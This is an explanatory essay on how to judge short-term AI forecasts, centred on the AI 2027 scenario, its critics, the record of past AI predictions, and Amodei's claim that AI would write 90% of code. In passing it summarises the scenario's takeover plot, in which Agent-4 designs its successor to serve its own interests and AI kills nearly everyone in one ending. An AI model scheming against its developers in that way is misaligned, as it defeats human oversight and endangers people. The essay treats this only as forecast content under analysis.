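# Judging short-term predictions in AI scenario forecasts

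## What AI scenario forecasts claim and what critics object to

An AI scenario forecast is a detailed story of how artificial intelligence may develop over the next few years, offered as a prediction and not only as an illustration. It puts dates on specific events, such as a test score by one summer, a new kind of AI system by the following spring, and a government's reaction the month after. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, runs month by month from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, by which time the AI in the story is far more capable than the best human minds. In the darker of its two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. Two terms come up constantly in the debate about it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that does such work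 far better than the best people.

Forecasters more often work with a single probability. They name an event and a date and estimate how likely the event is by then, such as a 30% chance that an AI system passes a certain exam by December. Such estimates can be judged only over many forecasts, by checking whether events given a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. A survey collects estimates from many people, and the results can vary greatly with the wording. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the middle estimate for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A scenario lacks the breadth of a survey and the simplicity of a single number, but it describes a sequence of events, including what causes what, who reacts, and what becomes possible afterwards.

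A scenario forecast differs from a novel mainly in the order in which its events are worked out. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained his method in a 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*. He observed that most stories "are written backwards" because the author has an ending in mind and arranges events to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026.

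That essay is the direct forerunner of AI 2027. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it described paid chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, a US-China fight over chips, and AI assistants that finally become useful in 2026. It also described a flood of AI propaganda that splits the internet into separate territories, which Kokotajlo now counts as a miss. The other forerunner, *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more an argument than a story. Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

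### How the authors wrote AI 2027, and what happens in it

Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. His co-author Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, described the work to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy organisation, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked out the figures for computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging.

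Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. They threw it out and started again many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. They added the second, more hopeful ending later. Lifland told Filan that one reason was a worry that a single ending would make the team look more certain than they were.

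The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands for whichever firm is in the lead, and a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-5. OpenBrain uses each model to speed up research on the next one. Some of the claims concern scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers test AI models. Others concern politics, or work inside the company that outsiders would never see. Six of them give the flavour:

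| Date in the story | Claim |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents that operate a computer score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, but struggle to find many users |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) 50% faster than it would otherwise be |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others; the stock market has risen 30% in the year; the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil |
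| February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human; 200,000 copies of it raise the speed of algorithmic progress to four times normal |
| September 2027 | Each copy of Agent-4 does AI research better than any human; 300,000 copies raise the speed to about fifty times normal |

In November 2027 OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve Agent-4's interests, and by December senior officials in Washington are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day. The claims for 2025 and 2026 describe a busy technology industry. The research speed-up then goes from 1.5 times to 50 times in well under two years, and all the dramatic events in the story depend on that increase. An appendix explains why the authors' uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026),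 by the same authors, estimates that the real world has so far moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for accuracy. They write that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they made theirs as concrete and numerical as they could, knowing this meant depicting one future out of many. Concrete claims let people check years later who was right. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writing out every step sometimes shows that a dismissed possibility is reasonable, and sometimes that a plausible-sounding one has plot holes nobody can fix. He thinks scenarios complement ordinary probability forecasts and encourages people to make both. Lifland gave Filan another reason for writing scenarios, which has less to do with accuracy: a story reaches a wide audience and feels more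 pressing than an abstract argument.

### What the dates and the milestones mean

Much of the dispute over AI 2027 comes from the difference between a forecast's mode and its median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely year. The median is 2030, the year when the cumulative chance passes 50%. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think the event probably won't happen then.

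In a note added to the AI 2027 site in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that his own median for superhuman coding was 2030. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and gives a reason why a median might be later than the most likely year. Any particular upset, such as strict regulation, is unlikely, so the most likely single story leaves it out, but some upset will probably happen and cause a delay. The essay puts the median at about 2030 or 2031.

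Alexander described the scenario differently in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten blog post that presented the project. He called it an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, a critical newsletter article, treats this as a retreat from an earlier claim that the story was roughly the median guess, and suggests motivated reasoning. That suspicion seems overdone, since Alexander included the qualification in his introduction. But the scenario's own page described it as the team's "best guess", and the clarifying note came more than seven months later, so readers had some reason to take the year in the title for a median.

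The AI Futures Project now uses three main milestones on the way to superintelligence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Research also takes skill in deciding which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them, which the forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill as well, and a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, including work unrelated to computing. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent only if its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead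 over the median professional.

In AI 2027, a slightly stronger version of AC, the "superhuman coder", arrives in March 2027, SAR in September, and superintelligence around the turn of the year. A forecaster could be right about the first milestone and badly wrong about the later ones. Many arguments about "AGI by 2027" remain unresolved because one person is talking about coding while the other is talking about all tasks.

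### What the critics object to

People who dismiss AI scenario forecasts as childish, naive or science fiction may be making any of several objections, and different evidence bears on each.

The complaint most people meet first is that the scenario sounds like fiction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He pointed to thriller devices, such as a troubled President wondering whether the AIs are on America's side, and complained that the text turns to politics just when a reader would want to know how the next model works. He also mocked the technical language, comparing "neuralese recurrence", one of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, to the positronic brain in Star Trek. That comparison is unfair, because the phrase stands for a definite idea, a model that passes itself richer internal signals than written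 text can carry, and Kokotajlo and colleagues explain it in an appendix. Marcus's objection to the timing is stronger. Nobody can schedule an invention the way a company schedules the building of a data centre, yet the scenario dates a model that never stops learning to January 2027 and the new form of machine memory to two months later.

Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science and scepticism, used almost the same label. In The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), he called the story "a sci-fi worst-case scenario", but he judged its basic elements "all individually plausible" and rejected the view that AI is all hype. Marcus and Novella made the same comparison but came away with quite different levels of worry, so the comparison can't explain much of either critic's view.

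Marcus also objects that the scenario's many details make it improbable. He called it "a house of improbable longshots" and, as an illustration, multiplied eight chances of 5% each, which gives a negligible probability. The authors do not dispute the principle. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, and Lifland gave the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. Neither side expects the exact story to happen, but they disagree about how a missed step affects the rest of it. Marcus writes that one late step delays the whole timetable, but also that one missing step makes the entire scenario fall apart, and these two claims are hard to reconcile. If a step is merely late, the result is a slower version of the same story, which could still be a correct warning.

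Most critics agree that the scenario is too fast, though they differ widely on how much. Marcus doubted that AI agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025 and thought it much more likely that they would spend years as demonstrations "still being debugged". Later evidence counts against that prediction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an April 2026 survey at the AI company Anthropic, in which staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times faster. Kokotajlo allows for people's bias in judging their own tools and puts the true figure nearer two, but even a twofold speedup would put the tools well past the demonstration stage. Marcus's broader claim, that the forecast was off "by years if not decades", has yet to be settled.

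Novella suggested adding twenty years and asked whether that would make anyone feel much better. In the otherwise friendly *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a software developer called the 50% research speed-up for early 2026 "plausible but too fast". He or she would also move the June 2027 scene, in which most of OpenBrain's human staff have nothing useful left to do, decades into the future. A commenter asked why decades, and not years or centuries. That is a good question for anyone who says "too fast", because the objection cannot be proved wrong unless it comes with an alternative date.

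Lunt did better in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He called the scenario "way off" and published his own predictions for the end of 2027, so that readers could hold him to them. One of the AI 2027 authors replied in the comments that he agreed with most of these predictions for the median case, since the scenario had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. Their views were much closer than the tone of the criticism suggests, because Lunt was attacking the scenario as an expectation when the AI 2027 author had offered it as a fast case.

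Other critics object to the forecasting models, the equations and charts published alongside the story. Marcus found the appendix on coding thoughtful but pointed out that it shows at most that superhuman coding *could* come in 2027. Only one of the three forecasts on its opening chart reached even 50% by then. The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked the equations. Lifland told Filan that titotal "did make some good points", and the team adjusted the model, though Lifland rejected the argument that such exercises have little value. A new model in December 2025 predicted full automation of coding (AC) three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the team had been too optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. By the next quarterly update, Kokotajlo had moved his median for AC earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

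The order in which the team worked has drawn less attention but probably matters more. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the writing began. The team made the timelines model late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and Lifland said the model served mainly to explain their reasoning. Alexander said at the launch that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and also "because it would be annoying to change". The year in the title therefore rests on one experienced forecaster's judgement in 2024. That judgement has some value, but the website's many charts might lead visitors to assume that the year came from a calculation.

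Some critics also object that AI 2027 has society moving too fast. The developer who wrote *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* argued that relationships and process hold organisations back more than their software does. He said programmers can already write fixes quickly, and the hard part is knowing which ones to write. He had never seen the White House spot a problem, devise a plan, gather ten people and complete a committee vote within a month, as it does in the scenario's October 2027. He also doubted that 10% of Americans would come to regard an AI as a close friend so soon after a product launch. Future Scouting claims that the scenario ignores chips, power and construction. That is wrong, because the text specifies the spending, the number of chips and the electricity for OpenBrain's data centres, though one could argue that those figures are too high.

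AI 2027 also has institutions change more slowly than the complaint implies. In the scenario, the Department of Defense integrates AI slowly because of its procurement rules. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. Kokotajlo rejects the general charge too. He told Collier that in his 2021 essay he expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, and the real number runs to billions. He admitted that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. The developer's objection is strongest where the scenario has people changing their habits within weeks.

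Finally, some critics address the scenario's purpose and effects. Marcus believes that the authors want to stir up fear so that people will act, and he "mostly" salutes that intention but objects to the result. He wrote that stories of imminent AGI are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the same expectation, and that a plot built on rivalry with China encourages hawks in both countries. This worry is reasonable, since Vice President JD Vance is among those who claim to have read the scenario. The authors deny any wish to hype AI and say the scenario is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. Still, Lifland is open about wanting the danger to feel real to a wide audience, and the team had Alexander, a gifted writer, rework the text to that end. The criticism concerns how readers come to believe the 2027 estimate, not its accuracy. Alexander's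 prose can persuade them of a date that he himself placed on the fast side.

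## Whether strangeness and past failed predictions count against a claim

By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI are each doing research better than any human. Before weighing any evidence, a reader will probably think that this sounds absurd and that people have been saying such things about computers for seventy years. Writers on reasoning call the habit of treating a claim's strangeness as evidence against it the "absurdity heuristic". The objection that earlier predictions failed is more serious, because anyone can count the failures.

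### The argument from strangeness

The argument's two premises are that the scenario's claims sound absurd and that absurd-sounding claims usually turn out to be false. Its conclusion is that the scenario's claims are probably false.

Nearly everyone agrees that these predictions sound absurd, but that impression depends on the listener and the year. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago most of his colleagues thought an AI takeover within their lifetimes was "unconstrained fantasy". They named signs that would change their minds, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, or AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He writes that "the wild prophecies have come true", and complains of people who name a new sign each time an old one appears. A sense of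 absurdity that shifts after every surprise to whatever hasn't happened yet can't be a good guide to probability.

Absurd claims are usually false, but so are most bold and specific claims about the near future, including those that sound sober. Strangeness itself counts against a claim only if strange-sounding claims fail more often than equally bold claims that sound ordinary.

Kokotajlo answered this kind of objection in June 2026, saying that weird outcomes have to be judged case by case. He conceded that "nothing ever happens", a slogan for people who always bet on the status quo, works well for short-term geopolitics. It should work there, because the questions tend to be about whether a war, a coup or a treaty will come within months, usually after worried news coverage, and governments mostly have strong reasons to leave things as they are. With AI abilities, the status quo is continuing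 change, so someone who bets that nothing will happen to test scores that have risen every year is betting on a sudden stop.

The scenario has China stealing Agent-2 in February 2027 and the White House committee voting that October. Both are short-term geopolitical predictions, so by Kokotajlo's own rule a reader should be slow to believe they will happen on those dates.

Judging case by case also has a weakness, because a good writer can make almost any single strange outcome look reasonable, and a reader who examines only that case has nothing to weigh against the writing. Alexander, who wrote the final text of AI 2027, seems to allow for this. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he keeps some probability on dates past 2045, partly because of a "naive overapplication" of "nothing ever happens" and partly out of respect for people who reason from past cases.

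How much is a little? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives a way to work it out. The numbers here are invented. Take 1,000 dated claims about AI, of which 10% will come true. Suppose that 50% of the true claims sound strange when somebody first makes them, and 80% of the false ones do. That makes 50 true claims and 720 false ones that sound strange, so the chance that a strange-sounding claim is true is 50 in 770:

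(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.05 / 0.77 ≈ 6.5%

The listener should therefore go from 10% to about 6.5% on learning that a claim sounds strange, and someone who started at 50% should go to 38%. Strangeness is thus weak evidence against a claim. It becomes strong evidence only where true claims almost never sound strange. If 5% of true claims sounded strange, instead of 50%, the listener's estimate would fall from 10% to 0.7%. That assumption might suit a field where very little changes, but Aaronson's colleagues would have called several true claims about 2026 ridiculous.

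Readers can also easily count a claim's strangeness twice. If the 10% starting figure came from the record of earlier dramatic predictions about AI, it already includes a discount for strangeness, because nearly all of those predictions sounded strange too.

### The record of past AI predictions

The result of that calculation depended mostly on the starting probability. The usual way to choose one is to pick a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one, and use the share that came true (the base rate). Forecasters call this taking the outside view.

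Critics usually begin with predictions by the founders of the field. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists all three. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* also credits Minsky with saying in about 1970 that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, and the other three predictions failed.

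The most popular modern example is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Hinton's advice was plainly bad, but the number of radiologists can't settle whether software reads scans better than they do, because hospitals may keep hiring for years after the software improves.

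Elon Musk's predictions are the most common examples of failed forecasts. Keenable's most precise example is Musk's promise of robotaxis without supervision in Austin on 22 June 2025. The service started that day, but with safety drivers on board. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes Musk's guess from April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and a post from August 2026 in which Musk expects AI to do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says that Musk has simply pushed back the date, and has twice offered to bet a million dollars against him. This record is a strong reason to distrust Musk's dates but a poor reason to distrust anyone else's.

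A list of overly optimistic predictions can't provide a base rate, however long it is. Its compiler leaves out the predictions that came true, so the list shows a success rate of zero whatever the real rate is. To get a fair count, someone has to collect the predictions first and check them afterwards.

The best-known study of past AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. The years varied widely, with predictions commonly fifty years apart, and 34 of the 95 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and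 their spread looked much like that of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They found that it didn't hold, since only 22% of the predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were therefore in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession:

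| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, as Armstrong warned, but the groups do look different. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because people who expect it soon choose to work on it. That is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the dates in AI 2027, since its lead author used to work at OpenAI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cited the faulty finding nine years after it was corrected, as a reason for caution about every AI forecast.

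The clustering around twenty years remains after the correction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes it as a persistent bias. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that a date twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is far enough away to spare them the embarrassment of being wrong during their career. Whether or not that explanation is right, it doesn't fit AI 2027, which named dates only two years ahead, well within its authors' careers. The complaint that "AI is always twenty years away" is fair, but it applies to other forecasts.

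The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then was bound to have failed. The same is true of any invention before it is made. In 1902, every prediction of powered flight that had come due would also have failed. The fifteen failures are also not independent results, since they all reflect the same non-event. They do show that the people who made the predictions were too confident, and that there was no reliable method in those decades for predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

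The famous optimists may also not have been typical. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, reviewed the history and put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions of that time implied. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same database, has six predictions from before 1980, which were probably more optimistic about how soon AI would arrive than later ones. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cites an early survey by the British researcher Donald Michie, whose 63 respondents were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The famous predictions came from the most quotable researchers, and others at the time seem to have been more careful.

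### Dismissals that failed

Confident dismissals have also been wrong. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 called the idea of harnessing nuclear power "moonshine". Nine years later there was a working reactor in Chicago. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* collects what experts and newspapers wrote about Covid in early 2020. On 31 January the news site Vox asked whether it would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No". The next day the *Washington Post* said flu was a much bigger threat.

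The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted such errors into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the facts needed but refuses to accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Rutherford's error was a failure of imagination, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. The Covid dismissals look more like failures of nerve. By the end of January 2020 there were plenty of reports of a fast-spreading virus, but it was uncomfortable to calculate where that spread would lead.

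*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, "pure fantasy". This was probably Schmidt's forecast on the podcast *Moonshots*, transcribed on 17 July (The Singju Post, 2025), that AI-based "world class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Schmidt reasoned that mathematics and programming use a more limited language than ordinary speech, and that an AI can practise them endlessly without any data from the outside world, so more electricity leads to more progress.

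Four days after that, Google DeepMind announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though formal validation could take several years. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers of new AI results, by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, and a computer checked the proof.

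On a strict reading, Schmidt's year ended in July 2026, two to four months before these results. It would be petty to hold that against him when surveyed AI researchers had been wrong by decades. In October, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had said almost nothing about its method. He said the system might be a step towards AGI, or only "a clever leveraging" of proof-checking software and artificial training data, with no use outside mathematics. That is a reasonable question about AGI, but it doesn't justify calling Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", because the forecast was about mathematics. Schmidt had expected success there for much the same reason that Marcus now gives for doubting it will spread to other fields.

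In Clarke's terms, Marcus's error was partly a failure of nerve, because the scores were climbing and he refused to follow the trend. It was also partly a failure of imagination, because nobody yet knew whether skill at problems with known answers would turn into skill at finding new mathematics. Todd, who is no sceptic, thought there might be a large gap between the two. He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". But he had still allowed for the possibility. Marcus ruled it out by calling the forecast fantasy, and he had no evidence that could support that much confidence.

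Schmidt has also made a prediction that failed. In April 2025, Straight Arrow News reported it under the headline *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, but a year later most programmers still had jobs. By July he was saying that only junior programmers would go away. In Paris that month, he warned that a consensus among people in San Francisco was "not necessarily true" (Sadki, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*).

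### Choosing the class

Both sides can therefore list cases that count against the other, and anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the right list. In July 2025, a sceptic could have grouped Schmidt's forecast with dated predictions of human-level AI, none of which had ever come true. Someone else could have grouped it with Schmidt's own forecasts, including his recent one about programmers, which was already looking doubtful. A third person could have grouped it with forecasts that AI would reach a given level on mathematics tests, where the more ambitious ones had been doing well. Each is a legitimate use of the outside view, but only the last would have suggested taking Schmidt seriously. The outside view doesn't inherently favour scepticism. Armstrong and Sotala's own example of it is Kurzweil's argument that AI belongs with computer chips and hard drives and should therefore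 improve exponentially.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. That may well be right for the question they study, whether AGI would transform society, because there are few comparable cases and people disagree about what those cases mean. But it is too pessimistic about smaller claims, such as whether AI will pass a given test by next summer, which have many close precedents.

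A reader can usually tell which reference classes are better without knowing the answer in advance. A good class has enough cases, collected before anyone knew how they would turn out. AI Forecast Ledger partly meets these standards, since it logs successes as well as failures. By August 2026, one of the five forecasts it had settled had come true. That suggests a 20% success rate, but with so few cases the usual 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to over 70%. The site also picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones. The five forecasts also differ in kind. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, a fixed test with a published score. The four misses were about radiologists, AI agents joining the workforce, the share of code that AI writes, and AI being smarter than any human.

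Most importantly, whatever made the old cases succeed or fail should still apply to the new one. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, early forecasters went wrong because they underestimated how complex perception and common sense are. They missed undiscovered obstacles, the reverse of Clarke's failure of imagination, which is to miss undiscovered possibilities. This explanation applies to a new forecast that depends on abilities nobody has built yet, such as the new form of machine memory that AI 2027 schedules for March 2027. It applies much less to a forecast that existing systems will get better at tasks they can already partly do.

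Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long something will take if it needs only work and money, but bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom tried to date a proof, and Armstrong and Sotala took the problem's age to suggest that one was probably not close. A crude base rate would have supported the same conclusion. In 2012 the problem had stood for 153 years. Given only that fact, and assuming there was nothing special about that moment, the chance of it being solved in the next 14 years was 14/(153 + 14), or about 8%. It was solved in the fourteenth year. Events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen, so this one case doesn't refute the method. But the rate was based on human effort alone, and by 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work,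 so the old rate no longer applied.

Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that people predicting human-level AI never did. Forecasters who predict test scores a year ahead find out within the year and can correct themselves, so their record is the better guide to the scenario's near-term claims about AI abilities. The claims about superintelligence at the end of 2027 have no such record behind them. A base rate of zero out of fifteen mostly reflects that superintelligence has never been achieved, and readers have to judge those claims on the argument for how AI would get there.

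## Restating a dated claim so that it can be checked

AI Forecast Ledger lists the claim that AI would write 90% of code as one of four misses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made that prediction in March 2025, and about seven months later he said it was "absolutely true" within his company. The two verdicts could differ because nobody had settled in advance whose code would count or who would count it. Forecasters call the rules that settle such questions resolution criteria. People who set these rules after the deadline already know the outcome and tend to choose rules that suit them.

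To be checkable, a dated claim has to specify the AI system, the task, the threshold, the place, the date, the judge and the probability. Some claims in AI 2027 come close. It depicts computer-using agents scoring 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, which gives readers a task, a threshold and a published score to check. It also depicts turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers by late 2026, but gives no threshold, so a 5% fall in vacancies and a 50% fall would both fit.

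### The claim about 90% of code

Amodei made the prediction in an interview before an audience on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). When the host asked about jobs, he said that we are not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, we "may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers will still have to specify what they want, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design is secure.

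Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced", and claimed in a photo caption that AI would write all code within a year. The article quoted Amodei's "may" for the twelve-month part, but the phrase "all the code produced" specified which code the 90% referred to, which Amodei had left open. The table shows what he left unspecified and one way to fill the gaps.

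| Part of the claim | What Amodei said | One way to make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| System | "AI" | Anthropic's model Claude, or any other AI model |
| Task | "writing" code | Writing lines that engineers merge, meaning that they add them to the company's shared code |
| Threshold | "90 percent" | At least 90% of the lines merged in the final month |
| Place | Nothing | Anthropic |
| Date | "three to six months" | By 10 September 2025 |
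| Judge | Nothing | Anthropic, in a published document that explains how it counted |
| Probability | "I think" | 65% |

The 65% comes from Ryan Greenblatt's October 2025 examination of the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He reasoned that someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about four and a half months, and so gives roughly a 65% chance that the event happens within six months. The other entries in the right-hand column are also choices, and a different choice can change the verdict.

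The place a claim covers matters most. Amodei was answering a question about employment in general, so the natural reading is that he meant programmers everywhere. On that reading he was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but a survey of 1,129 senior developers from the third quarter of 2025 supports the same conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that the survey's average for AI-assisted code was 23.5%. That figure can include code that AI only helped to write, so the share AI wrote itself was probably lower.

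Greenblatt chose the more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic. He estimated, partly from private conversations with staff, that AI was writing about half of the company's merged lines of code in October 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Eight months after the deadline, the company still hadn't clearly reached 90%. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anyone who heard Amodei that March and expected the share to stay below 10% was much further off than he was.

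Amodei's prediction is more accurate if all useful code counts, including throwaway scripts. Greenblatt thought that AI's share at Anthropic by that count was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure. Anthropic explains that its leaders include scripts and experimental code when they speak of 90% or more. This count may well be honest, but few people who heard the prediction would have guessed that it included throwaway scripts.

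The claim also comes true if it covers a small enough group of programmers. When Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, asked Amodei whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", and "not uniformly". Greenblatt's understanding was that only a minority of teams had reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, but Cherny is a very atypical programmer.

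Greenblatt was less troubled by the prediction than by Amodei's failure to admit that it had missed. In September 2025, as the six months were ending, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range in which the prediction could have either failed or come true. Greenblatt points out that Amodei had a commercial reason to make progress look fast. A judge with no stake in the answer would have been better, but only Anthropic could measure how much of its code Claude wrote. Greenblatt proposed that the company publish the number in a formal document and describe exactly what it had measured. The May 2026 figure satisfies much of that proposal.

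One miss should count only a little against a forecaster. Greenblatt, who had expected the prediction to fail, guessed that he would have gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei. A gain of one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened. If Amodei's implied chance of missing the six-month deadline was 35%, Greenblatt's would have been a little over 70%. This is a modest win, since even a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly accurate will miss about a third of predictions made at 65%.

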